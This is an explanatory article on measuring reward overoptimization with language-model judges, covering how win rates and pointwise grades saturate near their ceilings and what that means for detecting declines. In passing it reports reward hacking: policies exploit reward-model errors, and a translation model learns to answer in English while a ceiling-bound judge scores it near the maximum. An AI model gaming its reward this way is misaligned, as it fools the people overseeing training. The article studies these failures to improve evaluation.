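# Win-rate saturation and ceiling effects in overoptimization curves measured by language-model judges

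## What is an overoptimization curve, and how does a language-model judge come to draw it?

An overoptimization curve plots the true quality of a language model's responses against how much the model has been trained on an imperfect measure of that quality. Typically, quality rises, levels off and then falls, while the score on the imperfect measure keeps rising. Developers care about the curve because its peak marks the point where they should have stopped training.

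In reward-based training, the model being trained, or *policy*, writes responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness, so the score is a stand-in, called the *proxy reward*. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The reward model makes mistakes, and a policy optimized hard enough learns to exploit them. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives two examples: wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than before, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because they raise the score.

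An overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy reward has stopped tracking what people want. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. Goodhart's law describes the problem in general terms: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Drawing the curve takes a second score, one that the training never uses. This is the *gold measure*, which researchers treat as true quality for the purposes of the experiment. Human ratings can play the part, and so can a large reward model or a language model prompted to judge the responses. The horizontal axis may simply count training steps. More often it shows the KL divergence between the policy and the *initial policy*, meaning the model as it stood before optimization:

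KL = the average, over responses y drawn from the policy π, of log[π(y) / π_init(y)]

KL starts at zero and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the initial policy would rarely produce. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. At 6 nats, a typical response from the current policy is about 400 times as likely under that policy as under the initial one. For small changes to the policy, KL grows in proportion to the square of the change, so many papers plot d = √KL, which behaves more like a distance.

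### The experiment behind the curve

Human ratings are the obvious gold measure, but a curve needs accurate readings at many points, and the differences between points are small, so collecting enough labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, built earlier for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and treating its scores as the ground truth.

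The rest of the design follows ordinary practice, except that the gold model replaces the human labelers. A policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in the main runs, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time and tracked the gold score.

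The paper uses two optimization methods. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights step by step. *Best-of-n sampling* leaves the weights unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer, so a larger n means stronger optimization. One prompt in the paper's appendix is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). Results for single prompts are erratic. At n = 30,000, the selected answer was about a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. The smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only in the average over many prompts.

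For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues computed KL from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. The formula is an upper bound on the true KL, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states, and it can be very loose. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a toy case in which the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The horizontal position of a best-of-n point is therefore partly a convention.

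Two short formulas fitted the gold scores. Here R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality rises and β sets how strongly the damage accumulates. The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d* = α/β − 1. Substituting each d* into its formula gives the height of the peak.

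| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d* | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain lost at | 2d* | about 2.7d* |

(A caption in the appendix labels α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score. It is the location of the maximum.)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. The gain is still 1.20 at d = 3 and falls to zero at d = 5. The curve is therefore rather flat around a real peak. Overshooting the peak by a fifth reduces the gain by only 4 percent, which a noisy measurement could easily miss.

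Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before extending the experiment to n = 60,000, where the formula still held. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the start, since its slope at d = 0 is infinite. The two curves can't be compared directly on one KL axis, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Within a single method, β falls smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger, so a larger model delays the decline.

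*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four shapes that the true reward can take under methods such as best-of-n. It may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then recover. An experiment may therefore show no peak because the curve has none.

The gold score has no ceiling. It is a raw number from the reward model's output layer, which Gao and colleagues shifted so that the initial policy averages 0 and rescaled to unit variance. Neither step limits the score, so an upper limit cannot explain why their curve bends over. The gold model's own errors could still contribute to the bend, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models are similar enough to one another that the synthetic result may not carry over to real settings.

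### Putting a judge in the gold model's place

A gold reward model is no substitute for asking people whether they like the responses. It also fits awkwardly with newer training methods such as Direct Preference Optimization and its relatives, which train the policy directly on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model, so experiments on them have no proxy to compare with a gold model. Researchers wanted a way to rate any policy's output that was cheap enough to use at every *checkpoint*, or saved copy of the policy.

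Language models looked like good substitutes for human judges. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) prompted commercial models to act as annotators and labelled 1,000 outputs for $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65 percent of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 66 percent of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, which again matched the rate among humans in the same data. These are strong results for ordinary responses, but optimization has made the responses at the far end of an overoptimization curve unusual, and the agreement rates are little evidence of how well a model judges those.

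Other papers nonetheless replaced the gold reward model with a language-model judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to GPT-4's verdicts instead of gold scores, and *RePO* (2025) did the same. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept the synthetic design of 2022 but used a prompted model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard.

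A judge's verdicts come in two forms. In pairwise comparison the judge sees a prompt with two responses, one from the policy and one from a fixed *reference model*, and picks the better or declares a tie. The *win rate* is the share of prompts that the policy wins, usually with half credit for ties:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

Dubois and colleagues used 805 instructions and chose OpenAI's Davinci003 as the reference model because it performed about as well as the models they were training. The reference model is distinct from the initial policy, though experimenters sometimes use one model as both. The vertical axis shows the win rate against the reference model, and the horizontal axis shows the distance from the initial policy. Judges tend to favour whichever response comes first, so Zheng and colleagues had the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and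 counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

The alternative is a *pointwise score*, a grade for one response by itself. Liu and colleagues had their judge give a whole number from 0 to 9, mainly because pairwise comparison would have needed far more computation during training. In a checklist variant, used in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share met. Zheng and colleagues noted early on that single grades may miss small differences between two good answers and are likely to move more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes.

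All of these numbers have a top, which the gold score of 2022 did not. The link between the two kinds of scale is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every response a latent quality r, and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

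The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference r_A − r_B is the *latent quality gap*, measured in logits. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and no finite gap gives 100 percent. Adding the same amount to every r leaves every gap unchanged, so Gao and colleagues could put their zero anywhere.

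Reward models normally learn through this same formula. Rafailov and colleagues explain that training searches for the scores r that make the observed human choices most probable. A reward model's score is thus an estimate of latent quality itself, whereas a win rate is latent quality transformed by the S-curve, so the two can trace differently shaped lines for the same policy. For example, the 2022 formulas fall toward minus infinity as d grows, but a win rate cannot go below zero.

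### Where the scaling laws stand

Gao and colleagues described how α and β change with the size of the proxy, but they found no comparably clean rule for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a rule in which the best attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL budget. While K is the smaller term, the gain grows as √K, which is d, consistent with the early rise of the 2022 curve. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimization adds no gain and may do harm, because M comparisons can only guide optimization to responses of limited quality. This limit rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 about doubles log M, which raises the predicted limit by some 40 percent.

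Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0 percent for log M and 57.1 percent for M. Since log M fit almost as well, the case for the square root rests on the theory and on the larger proxies, where its advantage was statistically significant. They trained no policy by reinforcement learning and used no human preferences, and both gaps matter when applying the rule. But the theory shows that the attainable gain can level off for lack of information even when the scale has no upper limit.

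### The policy or the instrument

Suppose three successive checkpoints beat the reference model on 90, 95 and 95 percent of prompts. The policy may have stopped improving, either because the proxy provides no further useful signal or because true quality has levelled off at its peak and will soon decline. Or the policy may still be improving, but mostly on prompts it already wins, where a better answer doesn't raise the win rate.

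A fall in the curve is also ambiguous. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the gold judge's score dropped while the training judge's score kept climbing. They argued that a fixed bias could not be responsible, since it would shift the curve by a constant without changing its shape. The argument is correct for a fixed bias, but they concede that it does not rule out a judge whose errors change as the policy changes. It also does not cover a bounded scale, which compresses differences between scores, most strongly near the limit, where a successful policy ends up. If the win rate falls to 93 percent at the fourth checkpoint, the policy may have got worse or the judge may have begun to mis-score answers in a new style, and the four win rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

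## Why does a win rate against a fixed reference flatten near 100 percent?

A policy that already beats the reference model on almost every prompt has almost nothing left to win, so its win rate stops rising even if its responses keep improving. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how fast this happens. If r is the latent quality gap between the policy and the reference model, and p = σ(r) is the win rate, then the win rate changes with quality at the rate

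dp/dr = p(1 − p)

The slope of the win-rate curve is 0.25 at a win rate of 50 percent, 0.0475 at 95 percent and 0.0099 at 99 percent, so the same small improvement raises the win rate about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at 99 percent.

Declines shrink in the same way, which is the bigger problem because overoptimization curves are meant to show declines. Suppose quality falls by 0.3 logits between two checkpoints. A policy with a 50 percent win rate drops to 42.6 percent, a loss of 7.4 points. One that started at 95 percent loses 1.6 points, and one that started at 99 percent loses about 0.35. On AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts, those losses amount to 60, 13 and fewer than three prompts.

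### How many prompts it takes to see a fall

Random error also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the signal does. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population. The standard error, meaning the typical distance between the measured win rate and the one the whole population would give, is then √(p(1 − p)/N) for N prompts. With 805 prompts, it is 1.8 points at a win rate of 50 percent and 0.35 points at 99 percent. The fall from 99 percent is therefore about one standard error, and a different sample of prompts could easily produce it with no change in the policy.

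Small error bars near the ceiling can give a false sense of precision, because a one-point difference in win rate reflects a much larger difference in quality there than near the middle of the scale. The leaderboard of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that grew out of AlpacaFarm, lists GPT-4 at 95.3 percent with a standard error of 0.7 points, and an AlpacaFarm model trained by reinforcement learning at 41.2 percent with a standard error of 1.7 points. In logits, GPT-4's error is the larger of the two, at about 0.16 compared with 0.07.

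Dividing the signal by the standard error gives a ratio of roughly

Δr × √(N × p(1 − p))

where Δr is the change in quality. To keep the ratio constant as p(1 − p) shrinks, N has to grow in proportion. Comparing two independently measured checkpoints also doubles the variance, since both win rates contain error. A difference is significant at the 5 percent level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the number of prompts per checkpoint is

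N = 2 × 1.96² / (Δr² × p(1 − p))

| Starting win rate | Slope | Points lost when quality falls 0.3 logits | Standard error with 805 prompts | Prompts needed to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 340 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 530 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 950 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1,800 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 8,600 |

By this reckoning, 805 prompts are enough up to a win rate of about 88 percent.

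The counts in the table are approximate. The formula uses the slope at the starting point, but the curve gets steeper as the win rate falls. Using the exact falls and variances reduces the last two counts to about 1,600 and 7,500. But a fall that averages exactly 1.96 standard errors will cross the threshold only half the time. Miller's sample-size formula accounts for the chance of detection, and requiring an 80 percent chance roughly doubles every count in the table.

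The formula also treats all prompts as equally winnable. If they differ, the true slope is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts, which is always smaller than the slope calculated from the overall win rate. In the extreme case, a policy that is certain to win on 80 percent of prompts and certain to lose on the rest has a win rate of 80 percent and a slope close to zero. A win rate can therefore saturate well below 100 percent, even with a flawless judge.

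Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts lowers the counts, because a prompt that favours the reference model hurts both checkpoints and its effect largely cancels when their win rates are subtracted. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs across many benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about p(1 − p), half of what independent measurement gives. That would cut the counts to about 170 at a 50 percent win rate, 900 at 95 percent and 4,300 at 99 percent. Wang's result comes from benchmarks with right or wrong answers, such as coding and mathematics, so it may not hold exactly for win rates.

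Pairing also has limited power to detect a decline near 100 percent. If quality falls by 0.3 logits from a 99 percent win rate, about three of 805 prompts change from wins to losses. Even if no prompt changes the other way, this is weak evidence of a decline, since three coin tosses all land alike one time in four. Reaching the 5 percent significance level takes at least six changes in the same direction, which would require about 1,700 prompts at this rate.

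Reusing the prompts can also make a curve look more reliable than it is. Wang points out that a training curve shows the noise from a model's varying answers but not the noise from the choice of prompts, because the prompts never change. At a 99 percent win rate on 805 prompts, the model loses on only about eight, so the shape of the curve depends on those few prompts.

These calculations leave out the judge's randomness, which matters less than the choice of prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ranked ten models on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark, re-running the judge ten times on identical responses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate, and the number was still four after averaging out the judge's inconsistency.

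Even without a ceiling, published differences in win rate are often too small for their benchmarks to detect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected 53 claimed improvements in win rate and found that 70 percent were smaller than the minimum difference detectable with the benchmark's usual number of prompts. The median claimed improvement was about 7 points. A fall of 0.3 logits from 95 percent changes the win rate by less than a quarter of that amount.

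### Saturation with a perfect proxy

The flattening needs no flaw in the proxy reward. Suppose that best-of-n selects responses with exactly the score that the judge uses, so that overoptimization is impossible, and that the initial policy also serves as the reference model. Each comparison then involves n + 1 responses drawn from the same model: n on the policy's side and one on the reference's. If no two responses tie, each of them is equally likely to be the best. The reference response is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the policy wins the rest:

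win rate = n/(n + 1)

| n | Win rate | KL from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 nats |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.4 nats |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.9 nats |

Going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 adds 2.3 nats of KL but less than one percentage point of win rate. The policy is still improving as steadily as before. Its odds of winning are n to 1, a gap of log n logits, and for large n the KL is close to log n − 1. Each additional nat therefore adds about one logit, even where the win rate has flattened.

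Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling up to a KL divergence of about 10 nats. If they had plotted a win rate against the initial policy, it would have reached 99 percent with a perfect proxy a little over a third of the way through that range. A decline that began after that point would have been visible only if it was large.

### Ties

The n/(n + 1) formula is an upper bound, and ties can keep the win rate far below it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* illustrates this with a model that has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. As n grows, best-of-n becomes almost certain to return the good output. But the reference draw is also good half the time, and the resulting ties each count as half a win. The policy wins the other half of the comparisons outright, so its win rate approaches 75 percent, the highest any policy could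 reach against this reference.

In general, the limit falls short of 100 percent by half the probability that the initial policy gives to its best output. An open-ended request has so many possible responses that this shortfall is negligible. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", the initial policy might already give the best answer 90 percent of the time, in which case no amount of selection can raise the win rate on that prompt above 55 percent.

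Different responses can tie when a judge grades on a coarse scale, because many of them get the same grade. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67 percent of response pairs tied. If 30 percent of the initial policy's responses earn the top grade and a tie counts as half a win, a win rate calculated from those grades can't exceed 85 percent.

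Direct comparisons can produce many ties. When *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, matched its two strongest systems over 534 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol won 39.0 percent, Claude Opus 5 won 21.9 percent and 39.1 percent were ties. GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate is about 59 percent if each tie counts as half a win and 64 percent if ties are excluded.

Reversed verdicts add more ties. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) counted a comparison as a tie if the judge picked a different winner when the order of the responses was swapped, as Zheng and colleagues did. With judges from four open-weight model families, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 percent of cases overall, and in 78.8 percent for the Gemma judge.

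If a share t of prompts stays tied however good the policy becomes, the ceiling is 1 − t/2. Using the 55.4 percent tie rate as t would put the ceiling at 72 percent, but that is probably too low. The four families that Awuni and colleagues compared were fairly close in ability, and many of their ties would presumably become wins for a much better policy. Only ties that remain when one side is clearly better lower the ceiling, and the tie rate between well-matched models is a poor estimate of their share.

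### Errors by the judge

Mistaken verdicts lower the ceiling as well. Suppose the judge reverses a share ε of its verdicts at random. The policy then loses a share ε of the comparisons it deserved to win, and gains the same share of those it deserved to lose:

observed win rate = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

A policy that deserves to win every time scores 1 − ε. With 5 percent of verdicts reversed, the ceiling is 95 percent.

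A judge may also err more often in one direction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general equation, where q₁ is the chance that the judge recognizes a deserved win and q₀ the chance that it recognizes a deserved loss:

observed win rate = p × q₁ + (1 − p)(1 − q₀)

The ceiling is now q₁ and the floor is 1 − q₀. The distance between them, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. Every change in the true win rate shrinks to J times its size in the measured win rate.

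Guessing lowers the score half as much as reversing the answer, since half of all guesses are right. Perception researchers have long dealt with this problem, and they call trials on which a person's attention wanders "lapses". *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) models a lapse as a guess between two options, however easy the trial. A listener who lapses on 5 percent of trials can therefore get at most 97.5 percent correct.

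A lowered ceiling is especially misleading because the curve still seems to have room to rise. If the true win rate is 99 percent and the judge reverses 5 percent of its verdicts, the observed win rate is 94.1 percent. Taken at face value, that figure suggests that about 1,500 prompts could reveal a fall of 0.3 logits. About 60,000 are actually needed, because the policy is still on the flat part of the S-curve and the reversed verdicts add noise.

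A real judge's inconsistency on repeated runs is a poor estimate of ε. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a single verdict from its GPT-4 judge differed from the judge's usual verdict 14.6 percent of the time. If those lapses were spread evenly across all pairs, no model could score above about 85 percent, yet the same judge gave GPT-4 a win rate of 95.3 percent. The inconsistency must be concentrated on close calls, which become rare as the policy improves relative to the reference.

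Ayyagari's more recent measurements fit that explanation. Two runs of the same judge on identical inputs disagreed on 0.13 to 9.7 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on AlpacaEval 2, all of the disagreement came from 13.5 percent of the comparisons, and on those the runs disagreed about two times in five. Ayyagari thinks these are mostly close calls, though an ambiguous prompt could have the same effect.

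Agreement across repeated runs can also overstate a judge's accuracy. A judge biased toward the reference model's style on certain prompts may return the same wrong verdict every time. These errors lower the win-rate ceiling, but repeated runs don't reveal them.

The ceiling may also move during training. Fiedler measured how well a Gemma 4 judge could tell right from wrong answers to biology questions, and found a Youden's J of 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. The judge was grading correctness, not comparing responses, but a similar difference between an early checkpoint and a late one would bend the win-rate curve even if quality didn't change.

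### Telling a plateau in quality from a ceiling in the measure

A plateau at a win rate of 60 percent is good evidence that quality has stopped rising, provided that the policy could still either win or lose on many of the prompts. At that height, a gain of 0.3 logits would add about 7 percentage points, which is four times the standard error with 805 prompts. Results for individual prompts can help to check the condition. If the policy wins and loses on the same prompts at every checkpoint, even with freshly sampled responses, the win rate may have saturated at 60 percent.

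At 99 percent, a flat curve is almost no evidence about quality. It is compatible with steady improvement, no change or a modest decline.

Plateaus in between are the hardest to interpret because the same win rate can correspond to different gaps. An observed 94.1 percent corresponds to a gap of 2.8 logits with a perfect judge, but 4.6 with a judge that reverses 5 percent of its verdicts. A researcher can narrow down the gap by checking how often the judge errs on pairs in which one response is plainly better. Witton and colleagues describe a similar check, in which experimenters use very easy "catch trials" to see how often children respond wrongly.

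Such a test can overstate the problem. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however easy the task became, because mistakes on the easiest items in an experiment may mean that those items were not easy enough. Likewise, if a judge picks the wrong response in 6 percent of supposedly obvious pairs, its ceiling may be 94 percent, or some of the pairs may have been closer than they looked. Making the pairs more lopsided would show which explanation is right, because the error rate would keep falling if the pairs had been too close and would otherwise level off at the judge's true limit.

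## Why do a judge's pointwise scores bunch at the top of the scale?

A pointwise score saturates because the scale has only a few grades and the highest one covers every response above some level of quality. On a scale from 1 to 10, a response that barely earns a 10 gets the same grade as a far better one. Pointwise scoring uses no reference response, so a policy can't saturate the score just by beating a weak one.

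A pointwise score depends on how strict the judge is. A strict judge might give an average of 5 to the same responses that a lenient judge scores at 9.5. A win rate, by contrast, flattens even with a perfect judge, and comparing against a stronger reference model lowers it.

The two measures still have something in common. The average grade on a 1–10 scale is

mean grade = 1 + P(grade ≥ 2) + P(grade ≥ 3) + … + P(grade ≥ 10)

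because a response with a grade of 7, for example, clears six of the nine cut-offs above 1. Each term is the share of responses that clear one cut-off, so it behaves like a win rate against an imaginary response sitting exactly there. Once a policy clears all nine almost every time, better responses hardly move the average.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a response of quality r clears a cut-off at c with probability σ(r − c). The cut-off for a score of 10 is 0, and each lower cut-off is 2 logits below the previous one.

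| Quality of the checkpoint | Graded 10 | Graded 9 or 10 | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 50% | 8.48 |
| −1 | 27% | 73% | 8.94 |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 9.86 |
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 9.94 |

Going from −2 to −1 is the same improvement as going from 2 to 3, and in both cases the better checkpoint would win 73 percent of direct comparisons. But the mean grade rises by nearly half a point in the first case and by less than a tenth of a point in the second.

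With 805 prompts, the difference between 9.86 and 9.94 is still about five standard errors, so a statistical test would detect it, though it would look flat on most charts. A drop in quality from 3 to 2.7 logits lowers the mean grade by about 0.02, which is only 1.3 standard errors and too small to detect reliably.

An average near 10 can have three causes. The responses may meet everything in the rubric. The judge may be too generous. If it lowered every cut-off by 2 logits, the last two checkpoints would average 9.98 and 9.99. Or the rubric may have no cut-off in the range where the responses still differ. In the example, adding one harder grade with its cut-off at 2 would widen the gap between the last two checkpoints by 0.23 points, more than the nine existing cut-offs contribute together.

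### Responses that deserve their marks

*Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari et al., 2026) describes this problem in choosing a model to summarize documents. Five models summarized about 16,000 scientific papers, government reports and patents, and a judge graded the summaries from 1 to 10. On the hallucination criterion, where a high grade means little or no invented content, every model averaged at least 9.972 on each of the three collections. On a private set of 445 legal contracts, the hallucination averages of eight models differed by at most 0.00225 on a scale from 0 to 1.

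The models may have earned many of their high hallucination scores. A summary can omit most of a document without inventing anything, and when a model checked the contract summaries fact by fact, it rated 95 to 100 percent of the facts as accurate. But the share of important details about people, organizations and other entities that the summaries preserved ranged from 14 percent for GPT-4o to 46 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The hallucination scores could hardly go higher, even though the summaries could still improve in other ways. Fahimi and colleagues didn't compare their more spread-out measures with human preferences, so we don't know how much of the extra spread matters to readers.

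A near-perfect score can also fall because of a judging error. When the models had to compress several related documents into 100 words, the hallucination score fell by about 5 points on average. Fahimi and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge, which apparently counted omitted details as unsupported claims. A policy that learned to write shorter summaries during training could cause a similar drop without inventing anything.

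A researcher can test whether high scores reflect good responses or an insensitive judge by giving the judge worse responses. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro did this in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026). Their judges first graded mostly human-written reference answers in 27 languages, and the average scores exceeded 4.5 out of 5 for question answering and for reference translations. They then gave some of the judges model outputs from AfroBench, a benchmark of African languages. On translation and summarization combined, the averages of three judges fell from between 4.3 and 4.4 to between 3.3 and 3.7, and the standard deviations rose from about 0.7 to between 1.0 and 1.4.

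Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the scores were high because the inputs were good, not because the judge couldn't discriminate. The result rules out a judge that gives everything top marks, but it is weaker evidence about overoptimization curves, because human-written text and flawed machine output differ much more than neighbouring checkpoints usually do. The judge in the worked example would pass this test, since it gives clearly lower grades at −2 than at 3, but it would still miss a small decline among good responses. Without human ratings of the AfroBench outputs, we also can't tell whether a drop of about one point was as large as it should have been.

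### Judges that give top marks too freely

The test is more decisive when the researcher knows which responses are wrong. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Son, Yang and colleagues collected nine model-written solutions to each of 70 research-level mathematics problems, four correct and five incorrect, and reviewed each one by hand. Four judge models graded the solutions from 1 to 10 under instructions that reserved a 10 for fully correct, rigorous work. The two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, but the two Qwen3 judges' grades clustered near 10, especially those of the larger model. Since all four judges graded the same solutions with the same rubric, the clustering must come from the judges. Many of the high grades were undeserved, because more than half of the solutions were wrong.

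The crowding had little effect on how well the judges ranked solutions. The larger Qwen3 judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one 69.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 71.4 percent for the larger GPT-OSS judge and 69.0 percent for the smaller one. This is probably because Son and colleagues had each judge grade every solution 64 times and averaged the grades. Averaging can separate a solution that gets a 10 on 60 of 64 attempts from one that gets a 10 on 50, even though a single grade would probably be the same for both.

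Judges also seem to be more lenient when they see one response at a time. In *GRRM* (2026), Yang, Cheng and colleagues had two models grade machine translations separately and then grade groups of translations of the same text side by side. They measured how often each model gave the maximum grade on seven test sets:

| Judge | One translation at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
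| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

The translations were the same, so their quality can't explain the difference. Side-by-side grading would probably reduce top marks in any case, because it encourages the judge to put some candidates below the best. But the lower grades were also more informative. Gemini's rankings matched the correct order for 70 percent of pairs on average, up from 56 percent when it graded translations separately.

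### What top marks do to training

Bunching causes further trouble when the judge supplies the proxy reward as well as, or instead of, the gold measure. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four translations all get a 10, their advantages are all zero, so the grades provide no training signal. If the grades are 10, 10, 10 and 9, the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. They would be the same if the last grade were a 1, so a stray 9 counts as much as a disastrous translation. Some versions of the method don't divide by the group's standard deviation, which removes this exaggeration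 but doesn't help when all the grades are the same.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model against a judge that graded one translation at a time. The reward approached its maximum early in training and then levelled off. They measured the results with a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, which also saw a human translation of each text.

| Score from the separate judge | Before this training | Trained on separate grades | Trained on side-by-side grades |
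|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| English to Chinese | 76.8 | 45.5 | 87.9 |
| English to seven European languages | 65.7 | 8.2 | 83.9 |

The policy had learned to reply in English when it should have been writing in another language, and the training judge did not penalize this. The ceiling can't fully explain the behavior, because Yang, Cheng and colleagues saw it too in a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, whose scores have no upper limit. That policy, however, ended up close to where it started. But the ceiling did make the reward useless as a warning, because a reward near its maximum looks the same whether the policy has mastered the task or learned to fool the judge.

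The judge that revealed the failure also gave pointwise scores. Yang, Cheng and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the human translation makes the judge more consistent and that averages over a whole test set are more reliable than individual grades. Their argument is convincing when scores fall by 30 or 50 points, but less so for the last part of a curve that has already reached 95.

### Why a wider scale is not enough

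A scale from 0 to 100 doesn't eliminate ties, because judges leave most of it unused. The GPT-5 judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* could use any number in that range but produced only about 20 distinct scores. When the same judge compared responses directly, it did better. Among pairs that had tied on scores although the reference labels favoured one response, it picked the favoured one 78.5 percent of the time. The judge could often tell the responses apart, but the difference was lost when it turned its assessment into a number.

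Kim, Kim and colleagues varied the grading scale in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (2026). GPT-5-mini graded the same 2,284 responses on thirteen scales, with everything else held fixed. On a 0–5 scale, it gave the top grade 78.9 percent of the time. Some of those grades were surely deserved, because many of the prompts were mathematics or science questions with a definite answer. On Arena-Hard, a set of more open-ended prompts, the average grade was 97.4 percent of the maximum on the 0–5 scale, and widening the scale to 0–1,000 lowered it only to 93.9 percent.

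The judge also favored familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5 percent of its scores were 7.0, which is 80 percent of the way up the scale. Those responses might well have received full marks on an ordinary scale. Kim and colleagues reduced this disagreement between scales by telling the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent response. That instruction encourages top marks, so it doesn't reduce bunching.

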